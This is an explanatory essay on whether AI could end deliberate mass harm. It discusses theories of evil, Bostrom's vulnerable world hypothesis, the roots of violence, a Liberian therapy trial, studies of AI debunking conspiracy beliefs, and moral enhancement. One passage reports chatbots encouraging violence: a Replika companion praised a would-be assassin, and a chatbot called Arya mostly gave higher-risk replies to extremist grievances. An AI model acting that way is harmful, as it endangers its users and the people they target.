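# Could AI Abolish Evil, and What Would Make Widely Held Powers Safe?

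## What would abolishing evil mean, and what makes mass harm possible?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means people using AI systems to harm other people, as distinct from an AI system doing harm that nobody asked for. Much of the debate about misuse rests on one imagined case, which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In it, anyone can rent an AI system that is as able as the best scientists and does what people ask. A family could use one to research a child's rare disease, but someone who wants to kill a large number of strangers could rent one on the same terms.

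The worry is about as old as the present AI companies. In an early interview about OpenAI, excerpted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, co-founder Sam Altman said he wanted AI "made freely available to everyone", and the interviewer, Steven Levy, raised the case of a "Dr. Evil" who uses it too. There are broadly two answers. Perhaps an AI good enough to cure diseases could also cure whatever makes a person want to commit a massacre, which would make powerful tools safe in anyone's hands. If some people still want to commit one, safety has to come from how people share, divide, guard or withhold the powers.

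### What philosophers mean by evil

Philosophers use the word "evil" in a broad and a narrow sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) describes the broad sense as covering any bad state of affairs, wrongful act or character flaw, down to a toothache or a harmless lie. It includes natural evils, such as hurricanes, which happen without anyone's intention or negligence, and moral evils, such as murder, which result from what people do or neglect to do. The narrow sense covers only the most despicable acts, people and events. Better medicine and storm forecasts already reduce natural evil, and few people would object to using AI to reduce it further. Abolishing evil in the narrow sense raises the harder question.

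Claudia Card, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, based her account of evil on atrocities because nobody seriously disputes that they are evil and because their features are large enough to see. According to *The Atrocity Paradigm*, a review of her 2002 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines an evil as a harm that someone could reasonably have foreseen; that someone culpably inflicted, tolerated, aggravated or kept going; and that deprives others, or seriously risks depriving them, of the basics of a tolerable life or a decent death. Card considers a life tolerable if it is at least minimally worth living from the standpoint of the being who lives it.

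Card's definition does not require malice. She told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2001) that the wrongdoing could be negligent, reckless or merely callous, since "the harm is what distinguishes ordinary wrongdoing from evil". In her second book, *Confronting Evils* (2010), she replaced "culpable" with "inexcusable" but still did not require malice. Her reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that without both malevolence and the idea that evil is out of the ordinary, little separates evil from serious wrongdoing in general. Other philosophers require a special motive. Hillel Steiner, for example, holds that evil consists in taking pleasure in doing wrong. The reviewer's objection has some force against Card's theory, but it matters less for AI, because the cases that worry people combine extreme harm with a clear intention to cause it.

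The question about AI therefore covers one part of what Card writes about, deliberate mass harm by people. Mass harm here means harm that kills or ruins very many people, from thousands up to all of humanity. A malicious actor is a person or group, including a government, that wants to cause serious harm to others, for whatever reason. Governments or organised groups carried out most of the atrocities Card lists, which include the Holocaust, the Rwandan genocide and the Tuskegee syphilis experiments.

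### Three things "abolish" could mean

Abolishing deliberate mass harm could mean that nobody wants to cause it, that some people want to but nobody can, or that some people try but nobody succeeds.

Preventing mass harm is different from abolishing evil. Suppose a man sets a bomb in a room full of people, and police stop him in time. Some of the philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that his attempt was evil even though it hurt no one, while others hold that it only reveals an evil character. On either view something evil remains, but the people in the room are alive, which is enough if the aim is to prevent mass harm.

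Making sure that nobody *can* do mass harm has a different drawback. Most of the abilities involved are dual-use, meaning they can help or harm, so keeping them from a poisoner usually means keeping them from a chemist. The first goal is attractive because if nobody wanted to do mass harm, everybody could safely hold every power, apart from the risk of accidents.

It is also the goal most exposed to doubts about the word "evil". The sceptics Inga Clendinnen and Philip Cole argue that calling a killer evil explains nothing, because it amounts to saying that the act is a mystery or the work of dark forces. If they are right, an AI could not find and remove evil as a single thing, and would have to work on particular motives, such as a grievance, a delusion or an ideology. The label is also dangerous, because people who believe that evildoers have fixed characters may see isolation or execution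 as the only sensible response, and because any programme to abolish evil needs somebody to decide who the evildoers are.

### Motive, ability and a failure of defence

Each of the three goals removes one condition of deliberate mass harm. Someone must want to cause it (motive), be able to attempt it (ability), and get past the defences against it (a failure of defence). Amodei focuses mainly on motive and ability, following the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would put terrible weapons within reach of individuals and small groups.

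Amodei's main point is that people with the ability to cause mass harm now tend to lack the motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and so has a lot to lose. Famous exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have orchestrated the anthrax attacks of 2001. An AI scientist for hire would give a specialist's ability to people who lack the specialist's patience and reasons to hold back.

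Some rough arithmetic makes the point clearer. Let *N* be the number of people in the world, *m* the share who want to do mass harm, *a* the share of those who are able to attempt it, and *r* the interception rate, meaning the share of attempts that defenders stop before they do mass harm. If everyone who is both willing and able tries once, the number of attacks that get through is

*N* × *m* × *a* × (1 − *r*).

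The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction if it became really easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If one in ten thousand of them has the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.8. If AI gives the skill to all of them, there are 8,000 attackers, and defenders who stop 99 per cent of them still let 80 through. The figures for skill and interception are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *m* either, but the formula does show that cheap expert help adds to the danger by raising *a*. If Amodei is right that skill and murderous intent rarely occur in the same person, *a* is now even lower than the share of skilled people in the general population, and so has further to rise.

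Writers on this subject keep returning to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) recounts that the cult was founded in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. After its leaders failed to win political power in 1990, they went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. In 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police raids found enough sarin to kill over four million. The cult had the motive for mass killing, and the authorities had not stopped it in time, so much of the difference between four million and 14 seems to be due to a lack of ability. Nielsen fears that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would increase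 "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

Plenty of mass harm has no malicious actor behind it, so removing malice would not prevent it. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the deportation of Jews to the Nazi camps, attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness" rather than monstrous motives. She called this the banality of evil, and philosophers still dispute whether ordinary people can be a regular source of evil in that way. Greed and error do harm too. The Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) recalls that Thomas Midgley, the inventor of leaded petrol, knew about lead poisoning because he had suffered from it. Yet the profits were enormous, and less harmful alternatives were not adopted until legislators stepped in.

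### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, annoyed by a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, since persuading colleagues not to publish would have meant telling them why. If nuclear physics had been banned, the dismissed physicists would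 have wondered why, and some would eventually have guessed. No government could have confiscated all the metal and glass. In Bostrom's "optimistic" version of this "easy nukes" scenario, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live with informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down altogether.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both phrases. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. (Fifteen per cent is more than double the combined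 toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, as a share of population.) The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present one, and has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
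- People and states have the wide range of motives familiar from human life. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom then sorts vulnerabilities by what drives the destruction. Easy nukes illustrate Type-1, where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone could bring about ruin. The more destructive the technology, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could in that year produce a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

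In Type-2a, powerful actors, typically states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which neither side could hide its missile submarines, so only the side that struck first would come through relatively unscathed. In Type-2b, a great many people each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the combined damage is ruinous. This would happen if the climate were so sensitive that ordinary emissions brought 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. Type-0 is bad luck, in which even well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology that carries a hidden risk. To show that experts miscalculate, Bostrom cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb that American scientists expected to yield 6 megatons yielded 15. A decade or so earlier, scientists on the same weapons programme had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion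 would not ignite the atmosphere.

Only Type-1 depends on people who want destruction for its own sake or do not care what they would lose by it. An AI that removed the wish to do mass harm would not change Type-2b or Type-0, and would help with Type-2a only if it also changed the minds of frightened governments.

Bostrom lists four possible ways to stabilise a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
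2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the usual human range of motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

The first of these would reduce people's ability to cause mass harm, the second their motive, and the third the chance that an attempt succeeds. The fourth would address rivalry between states. Bostrom thinks the first two hold only limited promise, and he looks to policing and governance for general protection. He does not judge whether that protection would be worth the risk of tyranny.

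Ordinary defences, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, have no separate place on the list. Bostrom still accounts for them, because he considers a vulnerability closed once people can affordably stop the technology from causing unacceptable damage. But he worries about worlds where protection arrives late or never. Much of the disagreement over AI is about how common such worlds are, which depends on the particular technologies.

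### Recipes for ruin

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls the Type-1 danger a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple, inexpensive recipe that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that people will eventually find some under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner, but he states this as his opinion without arguing for it in detail.

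In his earlier *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he sets out a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that anyone will attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition lasts. The economist Robin Hanson is closer to this view. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he doubts the common claim that guns, germs, planes and computers let small groups do more and more damage, and says he has yet to see a data series with such a trend. It is fair to ask for this data from anyone who claims a steady rise, but its absence counts for less against Bostrom, whose black ball would come as a jump. For example, data on bomb sizes up to 1944 would have been little help in predicting the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

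Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy even though it hasn't happened yet, which weakens one argument for the friendly view. His reason is that natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and at random, whereas a person who understands the subject searches on purpose. A hired AI scientist would also search on purpose. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. Yet with a little oxygen and an intense spark they could set the sand alight, and the heat would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen to feed the fire. They would have no reason to suspect this until they learned enough chemistry.

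Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on its surroundings. A pathogen that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less of a threat in a world that built an effective missile shield first. Nielsen allows that there may be "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. His example, which he considers implausible, is an easy way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. The only protection he sees against such a recipe is to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. Once it became public, safety would depend on catching everyone who set out to use it, or on nobody wanting to.

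## Could AI remove the wish to do harm?

Whether AI could create a world in which nobody wants to commit a massacre depends on why some people want to now. Psychologists disagree about the reasons, and a remedy that works on a greedy man may not work on one who believes he is saving the world.

### Where the wish comes from

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister, in *Human Evil*, traces violence to four roots. Some people hurt others to get something, such as money. Some lash out when someone or something threatens their high opinion of themselves, which he calls threatened egotism. Idealists kill because they think a noble goal requires it, and sadists because they enjoy it. He blames idealists for the highest death tolls of the twentieth century, in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China, though he grants that ideals have sometimes been a cover for baser motives. Some crusaders, for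 example, hoped to get rich, but many honestly believed they were doing God's work.

The roots differ in what a victim can do about them. A robber will usually go away if he gets the money, and an insulted man may stop once he feels he has restored his pride. An idealist who thinks the cause requires the victim's death is much harder to bargain with, and a sadist wants the suffering itself. A reasonable first guess is that the roots a victim can do least about would also be the hardest for an AI to remove. Unfortunately, the easiest root, the desire for material gain, doesn't seem to cause the most violence. *Dark Side of Self esteem*, a review of research on aggression and crime by Baumeister and colleagues, concludes that only a minority of violence is a rational way to get or protect material rewards. Most crimes bring in little money, and wars harm both sides. The reviewers think threatened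 egotism is the most common cause.

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai give morality a much bigger role. In *How do we end violence?*, a chapter of their book *Virtuous Violence*, Fiske and Rai (2014) write that people sometimes feel they have to hurt someone to be good, just or honourable. On their account, killers are often trying to put a relationship right, for example by avenging a brother or punishing a traitor. In The Marshall Project's interview *Can violence be virtuous* (2015), the interviewer cites their finding that more than half of urban homicides come from vendettas between individuals or groups.

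Fiske and Rai claim that *most* violence is morally motivated, which is hard to establish, because a killer who invents a justification afterwards can sound just like one who felt a duty at the time. They also accept, in *The prevailing wisdom* (2014), another chapter of the book, that people usually have several conflicting motives at once. But the weaker claim, that a good deal of violence feels right to the person doing it, is still a problem for any plan to abolish evil by making people more moral. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote a manifesto of some 35,000 words to justify his bombings.

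A different approach looks at the person instead of the motive. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
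- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed dark traits, and that a dictator's personality can substantially affect how much harm he does. The evidence is mostly historical, and they admit that historians may look harder for dark traits in rulers who did great harm. They also report that people with these traits are more likely to support political violence and adopt dangerous ideologies. If so, someone with these traits who is talked out of one ideology might just look for another.

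### Abundance and security

If AI made food, housing and medicine so cheap that nobody had to steal, it would remove much of the violence people commit for gain and some of the wars governments fight over resources. It would do less to prevent harm done out of pride, because high rank stays scarce however rich everyone is, and insults hurt rich people too. It would probably do least to prevent harm done for ideals or out of sadism. Osama bin Laden came from one of the wealthiest families in Saudi Arabia, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists.

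Abundance might still help indirectly. Althaus and Baumann list poverty, inequality, political instability and a widespread sense of grievance among the conditions that may help malevolent people rise to power. Security might help too, since frightened governments do things that safe ones would not. (Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, goes as far as to claim that completely secure power would make most of its holders better people.)

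A trial in Liberia gives some evidence of how money affects violent men. In Monrovia, the capital, researchers and a local charity recruited 999 men, aged 25 on average, who were actively involved in crime and violence. The men drew lots for eight weeks of group therapy, and later for a grant of $200, about three months' earnings, to spend as they liked, so each man got therapy, cash, both or neither. *Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) reports the results after a year, and *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) reports those from roughly a decade after the programme.

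Cash alone made the men better off for a few months. Most put it into small businesses such as petty trading, but within a year most of the businesses had failed because of theft, seizure by the authorities, illness or bad weather. Cash alone had no clear effect on crime and violence after one month, one year or ten years. This is evidence against the idea that a bit more money makes violent men peaceful, but only weak evidence against the idea that abundance would. The men received a single grant, not a lifetime of comfort, and they lived in one of the poorest countries in the world, where the authorities may confiscate a trader's stock.

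### Therapy and advice

The therapy in Liberia, a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, did more. It taught the men to notice harmful automatic thoughts and practise reacting differently. The counsellors were not psychologists, and most had belonged to armed groups or been criminals themselves. Working in pairs, they led groups of 20 men three times a week for three to four hours, and visited the men at home or work on other days. The men practised managing anger, planning ahead and behaving as ordinary members of society. The therapy cost about $189 per man, or about $530 including the grant and administration.

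Blattman and his colleagues combined seven measures, including theft, drug selling, fighting and carrying a weapon, into one index of antisocial behaviour. A month after the programme, therapy alone had lowered the index by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the control group, but most of this effect faded within a year. Among men who also received the cash, a reduction of about that size lasted. The researchers suspected the money gave these men time to practise their new habits without going hungry.

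After ten years, antisocial behaviour was 0.20 standard deviations lower with therapy alone (p = 0.059) and 0.25 lower with therapy plus cash (p = 0.019). The first result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the second meets it. Men in the control group reported an average of 1.8 thefts or robberies in the previous two weeks, and men who had had therapy, with or without cash, reported about one fewer. The researchers also asked scholars who had cited the earlier results what they expected after ten years, and almost all of the 30 who replied seem to have been wrong in predicting no remaining effect from therapy alone.

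All of these findings rely on the men's own reports. To check them, a Liberian researcher spent several days getting to know each man in a sample after the one-year survey. The survey answers about four sensitive behaviours, including theft and marijuana use, matched the researcher's conclusions about 80 per cent of the time. The effects also did not shrink between the first year and the tenth, which is reassuring because they might have shrunk if the men had merely been repeating their lessons to please the interviewers.

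Nearly all the benefit went to the quarter of men who had been most violent and criminal at the start. Their antisocial behaviour fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy and 1.25 with therapy plus cash, while the effect on everyone else was close to zero. The researchers found signs of more patience and somewhat better self-control, but no evidence that the men's values or identity had changed, although the programme was meant to change them.

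This fits Baumeister's suggestion. He doubts that anyone will eradicate the four roots soon, but he thinks we can prevent violence without doing so, because "we can simply strengthen the restraints". It fits less well with Fiske and Rai, who deny that most violence comes from a breakdown of morals. Perhaps each theory is right about a different kind of violence, and street robbery happens mostly because restraint fails.

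An AI might be able to offer this sort of help very cheaply to anyone with a phone, at the moment they lose their temper. The Liberian programme suggests that the counsellor doesn't need a degree. But the men may have benefited partly from the company of someone who had left the same life behind, which an AI can't provide.

Even if it worked, it would probably reduce robberies and stabbings more than mass harm. A cult that spends years learning to make nerve agent is already patient, and better self-control might even help it. Althaus and Baumann think people who are cruel, manipulative and free of guilt are probably more dangerous if they are not also impulsive, since they stay out of prison and hide what they are like. Such people have no reason to see a therapist, and Althaus and Baumann knew of no established treatment for malevolence.

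### Persuasion

An idealist's plans usually rest on some claim about the world, for instance that a certain group secretly runs it. If the claim is false, an AI might be able to talk him out of it. Many psychologists used to doubt that evidence could do much to change such beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue against it. Their confidence fell 16.8 points more in one experiment, and 12.3 points more in another, than that of people who talked to the AI about something else.

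In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later tested why this works, removing one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Halving the length of the AI's replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, and warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. But when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. In the second experiment, which used a newer model, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4.

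The experiments could detect only large differences between most of these versions, so framing may matter a little. Still, the facts seem to produce most of the effect. This is good news, because a method that depends on evidence should work better for true claims than for false ones, at least while the AI is truthful.

The effects are large for this field, but in the second experiment the average rating after a full conversation was still about 66, on the "probably true" side of the scale. Of the people who had started on that side, 23 per cent crossed to the other.

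In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues describe a January 2025 experiment on 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Discussing the theory with an AI reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group, about as much as for other conspiracy theories, though the effect was weaker among the most antisemitic. The researchers found no significant effect on average feelings towards Jews. But among the 266 people who had started out unfavourable, those who discussed their theory with the AI ended up about 7 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, than those in the control group. The researchers estimate that about half of the effect on belief remained a month later. It shrank mostly because the control group's belief fell, while the people who had talked with the AI regained only about 3 of the 15 points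 they had lost.

The trials most relevant to violence are in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited believers in conspiracy theories within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Little was known about either gunman, so the AI had fewer facts to work with, but a conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else. In the Kirk trial, the researchers also asked about support for political violence and found no effect. They suggest that support had little room to fall, because it averaged only about 12 points even among people who had not discussed the killing with the AI.

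That result shows how hard it is to learn about mass harm from trials like these. If Bostrom is right that perhaps one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction, a trial with 1,000 people will almost never include one. The participants had also agreed to take a survey and talk to a chatbot, which a committed terrorist might refuse to do. Researchers writing for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) are exploring chatbots that would steer people at risk of extremism towards help offline, but they warn that automated methods for finding such people often flag the wrong ones.

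There is evidence that AI can reduce ordinary political polarisation. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots made a person's most polarised views less extreme by arguing against them. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports effects that lasted a month, but the chatbot did no better at reducing overall polarisation than a fixed text or people with a financial incentive to persuade. The main advantage of AI persuasion may be that it is cheap and always available.

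This is just as true when the chatbot makes things worse. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 and psychotic, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Prosecutors told the court that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The chatbot encouraged him, though it may not have caused his delusion.

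*Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, an article in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, describes a study in which researchers gave chatbots extremist grievances and sorted the replies on a scale from rebuttal to active encouragement. A chatbot called Arya did worst. Of its 180 replies, 162 were higher-risk, and it sometimes added conspiracy theories that the user hadn't asked for. A chatbot can also discourage violence while agreeing with the story that makes violence seem reasonable, and this is easy to miss in a test that only checks for forbidden words.

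Rabb and his colleagues have put a debunking chatbot online for public use, but they see getting people to talk to it as a central challenge. People with a grievance can choose a chatbot that agrees with them instead, and those who most need to hear a counterargument seem the least likely to seek one out. A chatbot also has few false beliefs to correct when the grievance is real or the dispute is about values, since someone who knows all the facts can still think that humanity deserves to die.

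### Changing motives directly

If talking isn't enough, one could try to change people's motives more directly. Philosophers call this moral enhancement: changing people's motives or judgement, by drugs, devices, training or advice, so that they act better. Therapy is a mild form of it. The best-known case for going further comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Their argument goes roughly like this:

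1. It is easier to harm than to help. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few of us ever get the chance to save that many.
2. Scientific progress magnifies this, so that a small malevolent minority could eventually do enormous damage. Making people cleverer without making them better would bring that day closer.
3. Human morality evolved in small groups. People care about family and friends, and much less about strangers, large numbers or the distant future.
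4. Moral education has been too slow to close the gap. Since altruism and the sense of justice partly depend on biology, scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen them.

Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that if a safe and effective treatment were ever developed, its use should be obligatory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. They did not claim to have found one.

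The first two steps are close to Amodei's worry about AI, and it is hard to dispute that they could happen. The fourth step is the weakest. If Fiske and Rai are right, stronger moral feelings could make some people more violent, because someone with a stronger sense of justice may also want revenge more. More altruism towards one's own group might not help that group's enemies. A useful treatment would have to change whom people care about and what they consider just, which is much harder than strengthening a feeling.

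Althaus and Baumann estimate that genes account for about 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality. They don't advocate genetic enhancement as such, but suggest that if parents ever use it, they should also select against the most extreme dark traits. Such selection would take a generation to matter and would reach only the children of parents who used it. Their more practical idea is to develop tests of malevolence that a clever person can't cheat, perhaps using brain scans, and to give them to candidates for powerful positions. Testing would not change anyone's motives, but it would need to reach only a few people instead of eight billion.

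#### The God Machine and the freedom to do wrong

The philosopher John Harris objects to moral enhancement in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He quotes a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks this freedom to fall is valuable, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing. He would rather improve people's reasoning and leave them to choose.

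In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson replied with a thought experiment about an immensely powerful computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. It ignores small lies and petty cheating. But if someone is about to do something gravely immoral, such as murder, the machine alters the intention. The would-be murderer seems to change his mind and never notices the interference.

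Most people in this world would never trigger the machine. They decide not to murder for their own reasons, as they do now, so they seem to have lost no virtue. Savulescu and Persson concede that the few people the machine stops lose some freedom, but they think the lives it saves are worth more. They add that people could agree in advance to be connected, as Ulysses asked his sailors to tie him to the mast.

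Harris's objection seems weak as a defence of the freedom to commit mass murder. Police already take that freedom away when they arrest a man with a bomb, and hardly anyone thinks they wrong him. It also seems weak against milder enhancement, because a person whose parents raised her to be kind is not less free than one whose parents didn't. The objection is stronger against secretly rewriting someone's intentions. The man under arrest still has his own mind, knows what the police have done, and can argue in court that they were mistaken. The God Machine's subject thinks he changed his own mind, so he doesn't know there is anything to contest.

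#### Who would decide what counts as evil?

This matters because somebody has to define "gravely immoral" for the machine. In July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb. A God Machine with a simple rule against murder would have stopped them. If Hitler's government had written the rules, the machine would still have stopped the officers, but it would not have stopped the guards at Auschwitz.

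Althaus and Baumann see the same danger in their own proposals. A government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, and a regime that treated all rebellion and independence as "antisocial tendencies" and selected against them could make extreme totalitarianism possible. Even a programme run honestly would make mistakes, and some of the traits it removed might be useful in moderation. Savulescu and Persson also recognise that the people who would have to develop moral enhancement and use it wisely are the same flawed people who need it.

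Enhancement could be voluntary, with different kinds to choose from, so that no single authority decides what is good. Many people might accept help with their temper or their prejudices. But those who like their motives as they are would refuse, and they include most of the people anyone is worried about. Compulsory enhancement could in principle reach them, but whoever controlled it could rewrite everybody's values, a more dangerous power than most of those it would guard against.

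### The people who are left

However well these methods work, some people would probably still belong to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that policy can shrink this group. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the residual, and recommends deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements, neither of which requires re-engineering human nature.

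The general claim is plausible, though a novel is not much evidence about how large that share is. The Liberian trial supports the claim a little, since the most violent men there were the most changeable. If Ćirković is right, that is another reason to avoid compulsory enhancement, which could create the sort of people it was supposed to cure.

Bostrom agrees that changing preferences can help in some cases. Where only a few governments have a dangerous technology, making even some of them more peaceful could matter a lot. He points out that the incentive to strike first would be far less alarming between countries with relations like those of Finland and Sweden. If only specialists in certain laboratories can use a new technology at first, screening job applicants at those laboratories could provide a few years of protection.

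Bostrom is much less hopeful about technologies that anyone can use, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause ruin. It might take only one, or thousands who each destroy a city. He suggests treating each order of magnitude for this number as about equally likely, and estimates that halving the number of people willing to carry out such attacks would then cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

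Suppose that 8,000 people would attack, as in the earlier example, and that the number needed for ruin lies between 1 and 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of them to give up helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. Persuading 99 out of every 100 would leave 80 people and cut the risk by log 100 ÷ log 8,000, or about half. No therapy or conversation in any of these trials came close to a 99 per cent success rate. If one willing user is enough to cause ruin, even changing the minds of 7,999 of the 8,000 would not prevent it.

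## Do more capable good people offset more capable bad people?

Suppose therapy and persuasion work as well as anyone could hope, but a few thousand of the world's roughly eight billion people still want to commit mass murder. An AI for hire would make both them and everyone else more capable, and optimists expect the larger group to win.

### Strength in numbers

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued to TIME in January 2024 for spreading AI as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and bad people always trail behind. He prefers this to keeping AI under wraps and hoping that bad people never get hold of it, and sums up his approach as "my good AI against your bad AI". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he gives the example of a hostile government that builds an AI to manipulate voters. He thinks its propaganda would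 never reach them, because everyone's messages would pass through a personal assistant at least as clever as the government's AI, which would filter it out as spam.

The numbers certainly support him. If Bostrom's guess of one in a million is about right, there are roughly a million other people for every would-be destroyer. They also have nearly all the money, laboratories and computers, and they can work together openly while plotters have to hide. John Harris, a critic of moral enhancement, similarly considers greater intelligence our best defence against disaster, according to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate.

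History also gives the optimists some support. Nielsen, who is much more worried than LeCun, points out that violence between individuals has gradually fallen over the past four centuries, even though science has greatly increased what one person can do. He also imagines a sceptic asking people in 5000 BCE to picture a world in which everyone has 1,000 times as much destructive power. They would presumably have predicted ruin and not foreseen the rule of law or democracy.

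This is good evidence that institutions can adapt, but it comes from a period when a lone killer could do only limited damage. Anders Behring Breivik, whom Nielsen mentions, killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. A country can change its laws after such an attack, but it might not get the chance after one that killed most of its people.

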